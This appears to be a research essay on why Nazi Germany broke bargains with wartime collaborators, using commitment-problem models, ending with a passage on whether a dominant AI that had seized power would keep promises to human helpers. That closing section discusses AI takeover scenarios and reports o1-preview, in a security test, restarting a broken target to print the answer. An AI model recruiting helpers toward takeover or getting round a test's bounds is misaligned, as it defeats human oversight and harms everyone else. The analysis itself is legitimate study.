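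An incident at Rohachiv, in Ukraine, shows how little the four conditions were worth. About fifty partisans came to the company's training centre one evening in June 1943, when 32 Dutch farmers were staying there. The farmers handed over their weapons, clothes and vodka without a fight. The partisans gave three bottles back, shook hands and left. Erich Koch, the Reichskommissar, wanted to try the farmers for treason. His police arrested sixteen of them without consulting the Dutch, and let them choose between detention and a military course with the SS. All sixteen took the course, but the SS did not release them when it ended. Himmler reportedly wanted them for the Waffen-SS. Those who refused went back to prison.

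Rost van Tonningen protested in vain. The Red Army was already advancing. The company had leased two estates near Kyiv but had to evacuate them after seven months, and by January 1944 it had left Ukraine altogether. Waffen-SS recruiters had also talked of farms in the East for veterans after the victory, and those promises lapsed too.

### Killings, trials and lost rights

Resistance groups began killing collaborators during the occupation, and in France many more died in the weeks around the liberation. Trials followed everywhere. The usual scholarly estimates for western Europe, leaving out German defendants, are:

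| Country | Killed without trial | Sent to prison, per 100,000 inhabitants | Executed after trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 80 | 633 | 25 |
| Belgium | Close to 1,000 | 596 | About 240 |
| Netherlands | Several hundred | 419 | About 35 |
| Denmark | About 400 | 374 | 46 |
| France | About 9,000 | 94 | About 1,500 |

France imprisoned the smallest share of its people but killed the most, even relative to its population. Its purge affected some 350,000 people, according to figures Barbier cites, but only 127,000 of them came before a court. Norway investigated as much as 3.2 per cent of its population. *Intended Pariahs* (2024) calls Norway's trials the most extensive in western Europe, because the government in exile had made it a crime merely to join NS or stay in it. The first decree dates from 1942, so people who stayed in the party took some legal risk.

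The usual estimate is that Soviet authorities had arrested more than 300,000 people for collaboration by 1953. Many went to labour camps. In Yugoslavia, partisans killed tens of thousands of captured soldiers and civilians in 1945, most without trial.

The most common punishment in France was "national degradation", which took away people's right to vote and hold public office and barred them from several professions. Norwegian party members lost similar rights and often had to pay fines and compensation. The Norwegian government later relaxed these penalties, partly because it needed the workers and wanted reconciliation. Most western European countries shortened prison sentences too, and by the mid-1950s nearly all the collaborators they had imprisoned were free.

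France also took action against dead collaborators. About 43 per cent of the fallen LVF men in Barbier's sample had received the official distinction "Mort pour la France" ("died for France"). An ordinance of November 1945 ended this. Officials began striking the words from death certificates and were still correcting a mistake in 1977. Barbier also found 65 judgments or arrest warrants against men who had already died, including 15 death sentences.

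### Who kept the proceeds

The Dutch Resistance shot Wim Henneicke in December 1944. His partner, Willem Briedé, escaped to Germany and never served a sentence. Dutch courts sentenced a few members of the column to death, but according to van Liempt, many more had fled abroad.

Dries Riphagen, an Amsterdam gangster who worked for the German security service, offered to look after the jewellery of Jews in hiding, then kept it and told the Germans where the owners were hiding. After the war he faked his death and escaped. He died in Montreux, Switzerland, in 1973. Pierre Loutrel, who had helped run the rue Lauriston gang in Paris, joined the Resistance in time for the liberation. He then led a gang of armed robbers that included other former members of the rue Lauriston gang.

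Respectable people had an easier time. Staf, who had recruited the first Dutch farmers for the East, became minister of war in 1951. Joseph Joanovici, a scrap dealer, had made a fortune selling metal to the Germans while giving money to the Resistance. In 1949 a court sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit 50 million francs, probably a small part of what he had earned.

In Norway the owners of confiscated property had the legal right to reclaim it, even from a buyer who had acted in good faith, but in practice many could not. *Valuable possessions were not returned to Norwegian Jews after the war* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2025) describes how the Nazis had killed every member of 230 Jewish families, and how survivors came back to find strangers in their homes and their belongings scattered. The state compensated large losses at a lower rate than small ones and made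 deductions for each family member who had died.

The majority of the 1997 committee estimated the uncompensated loss at about 110 million in 1997 kroner. The minority thought this far too low and valued all the seized assets at roughly 440 million. In 1999 the Norwegian parliament voted to pay 450 million kroner in compensation from taxpayers' money.

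## What refuge did Germany give collaborators who fled in 1944 and 1945?

Germany took in tens of thousands of collaborators and their relatives as the Allies advanced, but most lived in poor conditions. A few leaders stayed in castles and hotels. The others were housed in barracks, schools or camps, and men fit to fight came under pressure to join the Waffen-SS. Pétain and Laval, the best-known exiles, had not asked for refuge.

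### The flight

In August 1944, as Allied troops approached Paris, the leaders of the Paris parties and the Milice fled east with the retreating Germans. The Milice had helped the Germans hunt the Resistance, and its members could expect little mercy. Vandenhelsken (2020), in *Miliciens et miliciennes en sortie de guerre*, puts its strength at no more than 15,000 active members, about 5,000 of them in its armed branch. By the usual estimates, some 10,000 people, including wives and children, reached Germany with the Milice. The Toulouse branch planned to withdraw through Bordeaux, but the plan proved hard to carry out, according to Berrardelli (2024), in *Le Service d'ordre légionnaire et la Milice de Toulouse-Pyrénées*.

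Hendrik Elias and the other leaders of the VNV left Belgium on 4 September. They found Nijmegen full of retreating troops and went on to Lippstadt, in north-western Germany, following a Flemish anti-aircraft brigade. Estimates vary, but there were probably well over ten thousand Flemish and Walloon refugees in total.

The Dutch flight was probably the largest in western Europe. On 5 September, later known as Dolle Dinsdag ("Mad Tuesday"), false reports spread that the Allies were about to liberate the whole country, and NSB members crowded onto trains heading east. By the usual estimates, about 65,000 party members and relatives left their homes, and perhaps half of them crossed into Germany. Many were women and children. Mussert stayed in the Netherlands and moved his headquarters to the east of the country.

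### How Pétain and Laval came to Sigmaringen

Pétain and Laval spent their last weeks in power looking for a way out, and Becker writes in *Die Trikolore vor Schloß Sigmaringen* that they tried to contact the Resistance, de Gaulle and the Allies. On 17 August Berlin ordered Abetz to move the French government to Belfort, in eastern France, with or without its consent. Pétain repeatedly refused to leave Vichy until the Germans threatened to attack the town, a threat he had the Swiss envoy witness. From then on he and Laval considered themselves prisoners. They stopped governing but refused to resign, which left no vacancy for a more willing successor.

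In early September the Germans took them to Sigmaringen, a small town on the upper Danube. It was far from the front and easy to watch, and it had a castle large enough for a government. To make room, the Gestapo interned the castle's owner, Prince Friedrich of Hohenzollern, and his family in another castle at Wilflingen, about 15 kilometres away. That castle was empty because the Gestapo had also arrested its owner, a relative of the officer who had tried to kill Hitler in July.

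Pétain moved into the prince's apartment and Laval into the rooms next to it, with the ministers below. According to Becker, about 80 French people were living in the castle by early November, and the German embassy conscripted 53 of the prince's employees to look after them. Pétain read books from the castle library and went for drives in his limousine. Laval had no car, so he walked around the town.

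Klünemann (2016) argues in *Nur eine tragikomische Episode?* that Pétain's refusal to govern at Sigmaringen later helped his admirers present him as an upright man compromised by those around him. But by then he had little to lose by refusing, because the Allies had taken Paris and Germany could no longer offer concessions he could use in France.

### A government without a country

Since Pétain would not govern, the German foreign minister, Ribbentrop, arranged a substitute, the French Governmental Commission for the Defence of National Interests. Its president was Fernand de Brinon, who had represented Vichy in occupied Paris. Marcel Déat was responsible for French workers in Germany, and Joseph Darnand, the head of the Milice, for the French volunteers in German service. General Eugène Bridoux took charge of the prisoners of war, and the journalist Jean Luchaire of propaganda.

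Germany gave the commission most of the outward signs of a state. It declared the castle and a nearby palace extraterritorial, and Milice men in blue uniforms stood guard. The French flag first went up over the castle on 17 September, according to a local diary that Becker cites. Pétain boycotted the official inauguration on 1 October. HistoryNet describes German soldiers playing drums there while Brinon declared that the commission stood "side by side with the marshal".

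Abetz's embassy moved into rooms in an archive building, the Japanese embassy into an inn, and the consul of Mussolini's republic in northern Italy into a chalet. The commission published 134 issues of its daily newspaper, *La France*, and from November its radio station broadcast for an hour and a half each evening.

The commission had hardly anyone to govern. About two million French prisoners of war and workers were in Germany, but few of them recognised it. Many of the collaborators did not recognise it either, and Pétain never did. Becker concludes that the commission's members spent most of their time dining, talking and plotting against each other.

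Georges Scapini, who had negotiated for Vichy over the prisoners, also refused to serve it. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Georges Scapini papers* records that the Germans arrested him for this in December 1944. The French authorities imprisoned him in May 1945 and released him after ten months. A court sentenced him in his absence to five years' hard labour in 1949, and a military tribunal acquitted him in 1952.

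### Doriot's last months

Jacques Doriot, leader of the Parti populaire français (PPF), kept away from the commission because he wanted to lead the exiles himself. He first stayed with Josef Bürckel, the Nazi Party chief who had expelled French-speakers from the Moselle in 1940. In the autumn he moved to the island of Mainau in Lake Constance.

As in occupied France, German officials backed competing Frenchmen. The SS security office proposed that Doriot set up a committee to unite the collaborators and organise resistance to de Gaulle inside France. Abetz opposed giving Doriot a government. By early December Ribbentrop had recalled Abetz and replaced him with Otto Reinebeck, who had been the Foreign Office's liaison with Doriot.

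Ribbentrop also tried to get Pétain to cooperate. On 23 November he had Bernard Ménétrel, Pétain's doctor and confidant, arrested as a bad influence, but Pétain still refused. In January 1945 the Germans moved Laval and the other inactive ministers to Wilflingen, probably to get them out of the way. A local woman remembered Laval, a farmer's son, mucking out her family's stables and picking dandelion leaves for his lunch.

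Doriot announced his Committee of Liberation on 6 January. He called on the French over his own radio station to fight on Hitler's side for an independent France and a Europe without communists and Jews. Brinon's commission was too weak to resist Doriot's claim to leadership, and the two men were due to formalize a common front at Sigmaringen on 22 February. On the way, a low-flying aircraft fired on Doriot's car and killed him. Becker calls his funeral three days later the last public demonstration of Franco-German collaboration.

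### Ordinary refugees

By the usual estimate, about 6,000 French people, including soldiers and labourers, lived in and around Sigmaringen. Most slept in schools, gymnasiums or whatever rooms they could find. Many had left France in summer clothes and had nothing warm for the winter. Food was short, influenza and tuberculosis spread through the crowded lodgings, and many children died.

The best-known description of these conditions is *D'un château à l'autre* (1957), a novel by Louis-Ferdinand Céline, who had published violently antisemitic pamphlets before the war and worked in Sigmaringen as a doctor. The historian Henry Rousso, who wrote the main scholarly account, *Pétain et la fin de la collaboration* (1984), has said that nobody would talk about Sigmaringen without Céline. Klünemann objects to treating the novel as testimony, pointing out that Céline said he wrote it because he needed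 money. He also thinks the image of a haunted castle full of eccentrics makes the exiles seem harmless, when many of them had supported fascism since the 1930s.

Men of the Milice who fled to Germany usually went into military service. The Germans wanted them for the Waffen-SS division Charlemagne, which Chemins de mémoire's *The Waffen-SS* describes as formed mostly from the Milice and the LVF. By the usual estimates, around 2,000 miliciens transferred in the autumn of 1944, and the division had about 7,000 men. Darnand had hoped to command them but did not. Other miliciens worked in German factories, and some trained for the "maquis blanc", a plan to parachute agents into France.

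One group of 80 miliciens spent the end of 1944 at Wilflingen, sleeping in the castle's drawing rooms. The village priest found them unusually devout. He wrote that they still talked about a German victory, but he had the impression that they feared defeat and did not want to believe in it. They had left by January, presumably for the Charlemagne Division. In late February the Germans sent the division to Pomerania, on the Baltic, where the Red Army destroyed most of it within weeks. About 300 of its men fought in Berlin at the end of April.

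### Flemish, Walloon and Dutch exiles

On 13 September 1944 Elias offered to stay out of politics and help look after the refugees. Reeder and Grohé, the former German administrators of Belgium, agreed in principle. De Wever writes that most of the Flemish political refugees were near Lüneburg, south-east of Hamburg, where Elias's assistants found them living in very poor conditions. The refugees were also under pressure to leave the VNV for DeVlag. When Elias went to complain, an official told him that Hitler had made Jef Van de Wiele leader of the Flemings, and that Elias was now at Van de Wiele's disposal. Elias refused to discuss it and left.

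Van de Wiele set up a *Landsleiding*, or national leadership, in the spa town of Bad Pyrmont. DeVlag already had offices across Germany because it had been working among Flemish labourers there, and it did help refugees who had nowhere else to turn. But the *Landsleiding*'s main task was to recruit for the Waffen-SS division Langemarck. It declared compulsory labour service for young people and "youth service" for men of 18 and 19, which made it easy to push them into enlisting. The Germans also transferred the whole Flemish Guard, an auxiliary unit, to the division. Several hundred of its men refused, and could choose between the anti-aircraft brigade and factory work.

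Elias claimed that his protests ended forced recruitment and got some men discharged, but De Wever is not sure they did. Elias's obstruction clearly annoyed the SS, and Himmler ordered his political removal. At the end of December an SS official in Berlin told Elias to work with Van de Wiele or never see Flanders again. On 9 January 1945 the Gestapo took him to a hotel in Hirschegg, in the Alps, where he remained for the rest of the war.

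Léon Degrelle was in much better standing because he led a Waffen-SS division himself. By the usual accounts, he recruited heavily among the Walloon refugees, some of whom joined unwillingly. In December, Degrelle and Van de Wiele became heads of the new Walloon and Flemish provinces. Ribbentrop received Degrelle on the 8th of that month and Van de Wiele a week later, just before the German offensive in the Ardennes.

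The Dutch refugees had no government in exile to join. Germany put many of the families in camps on Lüneburg Heath, and some had returned to the north-eastern Netherlands by the winter. Going to Germany did them lasting harm, because after the liberation other Dutch people in the region thought them worse traitors than NSB members who had stayed at home.

### Was this a promise kept?

None of these groups seems to have had a signed promise of asylum. Germany still admitted thousands of small children and elderly relatives who could not help its war effort, when bombing had left millions of Germans homeless. It also provided poor food and housing to people who refused to enlist. It probably did this partly out of a sense of obligation, or at least a wish not to be seen abandoning its followers.

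But Germany treated the leaders according to how useful they were. Elias, who offered to do relief work without politics, was detained, while Van de Wiele found recruits and received a title. Elias had little leverage in Germany because he no longer had any mayors to withdraw, and his followers depended on their hosts for food and shelter.

Besides manpower, Germany wanted governments ready to install if it reconquered France and Belgium, which explains the embassies at Sigmaringen and the receptions in December. It had little use for these governments after the Ardennes offensive failed. Germany mainly expended men of military age as manpower, though their families received some protection. It held Pétain and Laval in custody rather than giving them refuge.

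### The last weeks

French refugees began leaving Sigmaringen for the south around the start of April 1945. Darnand had already taken several hundred miliciens to northern Italy to fight partisans. Laval left Wilflingen on 20 April, and the Germans collected Pétain from Sigmaringen castle at 4 a.m. the next day. On 22 April French troops entered Sigmaringen unopposed and raised their own tricolour over the castle.

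Pétain asked to cross Switzerland so that he could return to France and face trial, while most of the other exiles were trying to avoid France. The Swiss let him through, and he gave himself up at the French border on 26 April. A French court sentenced him to death, but de Gaulle commuted the sentence to life imprisonment.

| Leader | Where he went | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Laval | Spain, by German aircraft, after Switzerland refused him | Spain sent him away after three months; France executed him in October 1945 |
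| Brinon | The Swiss border, where guards turned him back | Arrested by the Americans; executed in April 1947 |
| Darnand | Italy | Arrested by the British; executed in October 1945 |
| Luchaire | Italy | Arrested there; executed in February 1946 |
| Déat | Italy | Hid in a religious house; died in January 1955 |
| Bridoux | Spain, after escaping from French custody in 1947 | Died in June 1955 |
| Elias | Stayed at Hirschegg | Returned to Belgium; death sentence commuted; released in 1959 |
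| Van de Wiele | Hid in Germany | Returned to Belgium; death sentence commuted; released in 1963 |
| Degrelle | Spain, by aircraft from Norway | Spain never handed him over; died in 1994 |

TracesOfWar's *Governmental Commission of Sigmaringen (1944-1945)* gives the dates of death for the commission's members. Spain seems to have decided whether to let a fugitive stay based on how much trouble he caused. It gave up Laval, whom France badly wanted, but let his education minister, Abel Bonnard, stay.

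Collaborators from the Soviet Union had less chance of escaping. At Yalta in February 1945, Britain and the United States agreed to return Soviet citizens, and that spring British troops in Austria handed over tens of thousands of Cossacks, including women and children. Most of the Ukrainians in the SS division recruited in Galicia avoided being returned because they had been Polish citizens before the war. Britain later let about 8,000 of them settle in the country.

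## Why did Germany break its bargains?

Germany signed few promises to its helpers, and it broke some of them. It abandoned its agreement with General Plechavičius in Lithuania within three months, and it let German employers ignore French workers' contracts. Far more often, it took the help without committing itself, which left the helper with only an assurance or a hope. An explanation has to cover both why Germany broke promises and why it avoided making them.

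Six explanations recur in the cases. Each fits some of them well and fails in at least one.

### Conquest and racial rule

The simplest explanation is that Hitler wanted to rule Europe and had no use for partners. On 5 May 1943 Ernst von Weizsäcker of the Foreign Office noted in his diary why Germany would not discuss the new Europe. Hitler had explained in confidence that all of Germany's neighbours were its enemies, and that "we must get all we can out of them" but promise them nothing. That same week, according to Goebbels's diary, Hitler told the Nazi Party's regional chiefs that the *Kleinstaatengerümpel*, the clutter of small states still in Europe, had to go as soon as possible. He had just complained about Hungary, Germany's ally.

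Ukraine fits this explanation because Hitler wanted the land itself, so a Ukrainian government had nothing to offer that he valued more. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) makes a similar point about Britain in 1939. Britain had been unsure of Hitler's aims for years, but it went to war after growing confident that it could not satisfy him, not because it had misjudged his aims. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him.

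Nazi racial doctrine does not explain Germany's treatment of Slovakia during the war. It ranked Slavs low, yet the Slovaks had a state and an army. The Norwegians, Dutch and Flemings, whom the SS considered Germanic, had neither. A high racial rank was a disadvantage for people who wanted independence, because the SS wanted to absorb them. Hitler's aims limited what anyone could have kept after a German victory, but they do little to explain who got what during the war.

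### Everything after the war

Hitler told Pétain, Quisling and the Flemish nationalists that he would settle their countries' future after the war. One explanation is that Germany lost the war before the settlement was due, and so did not cheat them. Postponing a treaty is not in itself a sign of bad faith, and the Allies also left many border questions open. This explanation fits Vichy reasonably well, since France's final borders depended partly on whether Britain was defeated and on what Italy and Spain would demand.

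Germany mainly put off settling what it might owe, but it could act quickly when it wanted to. It helped set up a Croatian state within days of invading Yugoslavia, and began absorbing Alsace and the Moselle within weeks of the armistice with France.

By late 1944 German officials had gone from deferring the general settlement to abandoning it. Papers Past's *New Order Abandoned*, a press report that came through Stockholm, quotes a government spokesman in Berlin as saying that Germany had "with regret said farewell" to Hitler's plan for Europe because it was no longer feasible. The following month Hitler nevertheless announced the annexation of Flanders, although he had already lost almost all of it.

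### Too many German offices

Some assurances came from officials who had no power to honour them. The clearest case is Abetz, who talked of a generous peace for France. The German propaganda officers who backed Vlasov also lacked that power. Rosenberg came to support them, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, after Vlasov said he would grant self-determination to Ukraine and the Caucasus, but Hitler then stopped them all.

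The offices also competed over who could speak about Europe's future. In the autumn of 1943 Rosenberg planned a large programme called "Struggle for Europe". Ribbentrop wanted to ban it but needed Hitler to intervene, according to an article summary in the Hungarian journal *Századok* (1998). Ribbentrop's ministry had its own European committee. Werner Best, who had recommended independence for Brittany in 1940, wrote its outline.

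Rivalry between offices does not explain Mussert's case, because Hitler gave him his assurance in person in 1940 and himself refused him a binding statement two years later. The rivalry did make it hard for collaborators to tell what Germany had offered them, but Hitler could have cleared this up at any time by signing a written commitment. He had little reason to, because his officials' encouragement was bringing in help and required nothing from him in return.

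### One client against another

Germany often could not reward one partner without taking something from another. A Breton state would have meant breaking up Vichy France. Pavelić wanted a coast that Hitler had left to Mussolini, and Slovakia wanted land back from Hungary. In each case, Germany sided with the partner it needed more.

This explanation does not fit Norway. No German ally claimed Norwegian territory, and Quisling had no serious Norwegian rival for Hitler's favour after the talks with the parliamentarians failed. Hitler would have given up only his own control of the country by keeping his bargain with Quisling.

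### Support at home and the power to withdraw

A collaborator's popularity seems to have mattered mainly when Germany had a choice of partners. German officials regularly complained that their clients had no following, and Quisling's lack of one clearly harmed him. But Pétain got no treaty despite his popularity, and Pavelić received a large state although he led only a small exile movement. Germany had no alternative to Pavelić in Croatia once Maček had turned it down.

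The last explanation is that collaborators gave away their bargaining power and had nothing left to withhold. Vichy fits this closely, because Germany left the free zone unoccupied only until the Allies landed in North Africa. The Flemish VNV fits less well. In 1943 it still had hundreds of mayors and officials it could withdraw, yet when Elias threatened to stop collaborating, Germany gave him no guarantee.

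The power to withdraw does not explain everything, but it leads to a more general account of why promises fail between unequal parties.

### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two states fight when both would be better off with a deal. One of his answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep it. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can rely on the agreement.

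People who deal with each other repeatedly can often solve this problem, because a cheat loses future business. The gunslingers cannot, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate. Fearon stresses that nobody in the example has to lie or change his mind. The two men cannot make a deal because each knows exactly what the other wants.

Hitler also hid his aims from collaborators. Fearon's analysis of threats helps explain why his assurances told them little. If a government risks and gives up nothing by making a statement, it will say whatever gets the best response, so the other side learns nothing. A statement is informative only if it involves some risk or sacrifice, as when a government signs an alliance or commits itself so publicly that its leaders would suffer politically for backing down. The same reasoning applies to assurances. Hitler risked and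 gave up nothing by what he told Mussert in private in 1940, so he could have said it whether he meant it or not.

Powell shows that bargaining can break down when one side expects to become stronger. Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide, and one of them will soon be able to take 95 by force. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out Powell's allowance for the delay.) That party can credibly promise the other at most 5. It may sign a treaty offering 30, but once it can take 95 it has no reason to accept 70. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by force.

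Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit a declining state, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

In the models Fearon and Powell built to explain wars, a state that sees its position getting worse may attack while it still can. Most collaborators had no such option because Germany had already defeated their countries. France came closest in June 1940, when it could have fought on from North Africa with its fleet and colonies.

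A helper should still distrust any payment due after the stronger party no longer needs him, and should ask for it in advance. The wartime record is broadly consistent with this. Bounty hunters and party mayors, who received their rewards as they went along, did much better out of Germany than leaders who waited for a treaty. France and Slovakia, by contrast, let Germany defer payment by exporting to it on credit.

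### A simple test

The reasoning can be reduced to a rough test of when a stronger party will keep a promise. It needs four quantities:

- *V* is the value of the help it still expects from the person it made the promise to.
- *q* is the chance that this helper, if cheated, can and will withdraw that help.
- *R* is what it would lose because other helpers stopped trusting it.
- *c* is the cost of keeping the promise.

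By breaking its word, the stronger party saves *c*. It loses *R*, and with probability *q* it also loses *V*. So it keeps the promise if *qV* + *R* is greater than *c*. The following numbers are invented, with *V* = 100 and *R* = 5 throughout:

| Situation | *q* | *c* | *qV* + *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The helper can hardly withdraw | 0.1 | 30 | 15 | Broken |
| The helper can withdraw | 0.5 | 30 | 55 | Kept |
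| As in the second row, but the stronger party holds hostages | 0.2 | 30 | 25 | Broken |
| As in the second row, but a competing client objects | 0.5 | 60 | 55 | Broken |

With these numbers and a cost of 30, Germany would keep its word whenever *q* was above 0.25.

Hostages lower *q* because they make withdrawal more painful for the helper, as the French prisoners of war did for Vichy. A competing client raises *c* because keeping the promise would offend that client. For the Bretons, *q* was low because they had little help to withdraw, and *c* was high because they were competing with Vichy.

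Breaking a bargain with one collaborator usually did little to deter others. Collaborators in different countries knew little about each other's terms, and they had no other great power to turn to. Mussert wanted the same position as Quisling, and Quisling's disappointments did not put him off. The main exception was Slovakia before the fall of France, when Germany was still using it to show other countries in the Danube region the benefits of cooperation.

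A low *c* also helps to explain why Germany sent back more men under the relève than it had agreed to, since many of these men were of little use to Germany.

These examples are not strong evidence, because nobody measured any of the four quantities at the time and it is easy to choose values afterwards that fit what happened. A better test is a period in which the quantities clearly changed.

### Concessions in 1943 and 1944

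After Stalingrad Germany was desperately short of soldiers and workers, so *V* rose. Its helpers had more reason to hedge or change sides because they could see that it might lose, so *q* probably rose too. And *c* should have fallen, because a country that loses the war never has to keep its promises about the postwar order. The same calculation applies to new offers if *q* is the chance that the helper will withdraw without one. Germany should therefore have become much more generous.

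Germany did offer its collaborators somewhat more over time, as might be expected. It offered the Baltic countries their property back, assured Quisling that Norway would be free and eventually gave Vlasov a committee. *The Goebbels Diaries* (1978), an English edition of the propaganda minister's last entries, records a visit from Vlasov in late February 1945. Most of these offers came too late to be worth much.

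Hitler nevertheless kept refusing concessions that would have required almost nothing of him. The best example is his rejection of the European Confederation that Ribbentrop proposed in March 1943. Its members, among them France, Norway, Slovakia and Croatia, would be sovereign states that guaranteed one another's independence. Ribbentrop hoped this would reassure Germany's allies, bring more foreign recruits into the Waffen-SS and discourage neutral countries from joining the Allies. He was even willing to wait for a major German victory before inviting the heads of state to Salzburg or Vienna to sign it.

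Laval, the French premier, was enthusiastic and offered Hitler land in return for a declaration. He wrote to him that France was ready to make territorial sacrifices in Tunisia and Alsace-Lorraine, and if necessary to accept a long German occupation of its Atlantic coast, to create an "atmosphere of confidence". Hitler was still dismissive of the plan, and the remark that Weizsäcker wrote down in May was part of his explanation.

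At the conference about Vlasov on 8 June 1943, Hitler said he would much rather have Russians working in Germany than fighting for it, according to the stenographic notes published in part as *Extract from notes of a conference of Hitler, Keitel, and Zeitzler*. He was worried that a shortage of coal would soon halt the production of ammunition and submarines. He accepted that Russians would need better food if Germany wanted the most work from them, and that deserters sent to the mines would have to be treated "in a really decent way". Hitler thus understood that he had to give something in return for help, but he was willing to give food and not political rights.

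Hitler's decision not to promise independence can be defended as a reasonable calculation in 1943. In May of that year he told the party chiefs he was certain that the Reich would one day rule all of Europe. If he believed this, he had reason to avoid such a promise, because he expected to be in power when it had to be kept. A public promise might also have encouraged its recipients to ask for more.

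But someone who cared only about advantage would have promised everything and broken his word after the victory, when nobody could have stopped him. Hitler let his officers make false promises to Soviet soldiers in leaflets, but he was much more reluctant to make a binding pledge himself. The treatment of Plechavičius is also hard to explain as calculation, since the SS destroyed his force even though it had attracted more volunteers than Germany expected.

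Ideology seems to explain what the test leaves out. Germany bargained over prisoners, ministries, occupation costs and rations, and the four quantities are a decent guide to those bargains. It mostly refused to bargain over land in the east, independent armies and the final ownership of Europe, whatever collaborators offered. Slovakia and Croatia got their states when Hitler was breaking up Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, and his remarks to the party chiefs in 1943 suggest he did not mean those states to last.

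Hitler took some promises seriously. On 10 May 1943, days after Hitler's remarks about small states, Goebbels recorded that Hitler wanted a theatre director named Golling to get a ten-year contract that another Nazi had questioned. Hitler's main reason was that a party leader had already promised it, and he did not like to go back on such a promise. This single anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests that he felt bound by commitments among Nazis in a way he did not with foreigners.

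### Why collaborators did not withdraw

Germany kept its bargains poorly, and some collaborators stopped helping it, but many continued into 1944 or 1945. Any explanation of why they continued involves some guesswork, because most of what they said about their reasons dates from after the war, when they were defending themselves.

Collaborators probably stayed partly because of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue because one has already sacrificed so much. A party leader who broke with Germany after sending young men to the eastern front would have had to tell their families that they had died for nothing. But collaborators also had a more rational reason to stay. Their past services gave them a claim on Germany that they would lose if they left and that no other government would honour, so they could still need Hitler to win even after they stopped trusting him.

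The size of each demand also mattered. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other would rather concede than fight, and each concession weakens the other for the next round. They fight only if a single concession would suddenly shift the balance of power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass.

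Mussert's dealings with the SS look much like this. He gave way on a political SS within his party, then on recruitment, then on an oath to Hitler, and no single step seemed worth a break. The Danish government, by contrast, stopped governing when Germany made several harsh demands at once.

Collaborators had good reason to fear German reprisals. Germany sent prominent Lithuanians to a concentration camp after too few men joined the SS, and it arrested Scapini for refusing to serve the exiles at Sigmaringen. Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, tried to take his country out of the war in October 1944. German commandos kidnapped his son, forced Horthy to withdraw his announcement of an armistice and put the Hungarian fascists in power.

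Collaborators who changed sides could expect little safety. Resistance groups were killing collaborators, and from 1942 the Norwegian government in exile treated membership of Quisling's party as a crime. Because this threat covered everyone who had joined, it gave members less reason to leave, although it may well have deterred others from joining. It also weakened the collaborators' bargaining position with Germany. In the terms of the test, every public act of help lowered *q* because it made the helper less welcome anywhere else, so Germany had less reason to reward him for the next one.

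The governments of Romania and Finland could abandon Germany because they had two things that Quisling, Mussert and Elias lacked: armies of their own and an enemy prepared to negotiate with them. Romania changed sides in August 1944, as the Red Army broke through its front, and Finland signed an armistice with the Soviet Union the following month.

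## How believable would a dominant AI's promises to human helpers be?

Some AI researchers worry that a future AI system could try to take power from people and might need human helpers to do it. It could promise them wealth, public office or safety once it had won. This section is about whether helpers would have any reason to expect a dominant AI, meaning one that no person, court or government could stop or punish, to keep such promises. It does not cover how likely a takeover is.

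Hardly anyone has written about this directly. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse case, in which people make promises to a "misaligned" AI, one that does not share their goals, and the AI must decide whether to trust them. The main works include Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) and Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris. Much of their reasoning can be applied to an AI's promises to people, but the conclusions are inferences, and so are all the comparisons with Nazi Germany below.

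### The sceptical case

In the test from the previous section, the stronger party keeps its promise if *qV* + *R* is greater than *c*. After a complete takeover, *V*, the value of the help still to come, would be close to zero because machines would do the helper's work better. The helper would also have nobody to defect to, so *q* would be tiny. Whether the AI kept its promise would then depend almost entirely on whether *R*, what it would lose if other helpers stopped trusting it, was greater than *c*, what it would give up by keeping the promise.

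Germany still needed French factories and Flemish mayors when the Allies drove it out, so the war does not show how it would have treated its helpers after a final victory. If a dominant AI no longer needed its helpers and cared as little about them as Hitler did about his, it would probably keep its promises less reliably than wartime Germany did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI that did not care about people would not give up even a tiny share of its resources for them. In a 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion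 fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to spend on a goal that is not his own.

People might hope to support themselves by trading with a dominant AI. Yudkowsky illustrates the usual argument for this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for a batch of either. If each makes 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours, so both gain even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods. But this calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it does not compare trading with Sylvania to seizing its land. Trade may also fail to cover the weaker party's upkeep, just as horses could still work after the car arrived but their work was not always worth the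 hay.

An easily satisfied AI might not mind giving up some sunlight. Yudkowsky doubts that companies will build one, since they profit from systems that persist with hard problems. His example is OpenAI's o1-preview. During a computer security test, the program it was meant to break into failed to start, so it found a way to start a new copy with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but much weaker evidence that a later system would want all the sunlight it could get.

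Yudkowsky's essay is about whether an AI would spare humanity in general, not whether it would repay human helpers. He says the Arnault comparison makes only a narrow point, and he accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current training methods cannot reliably produce such an AI.

### Why it might pay anyway

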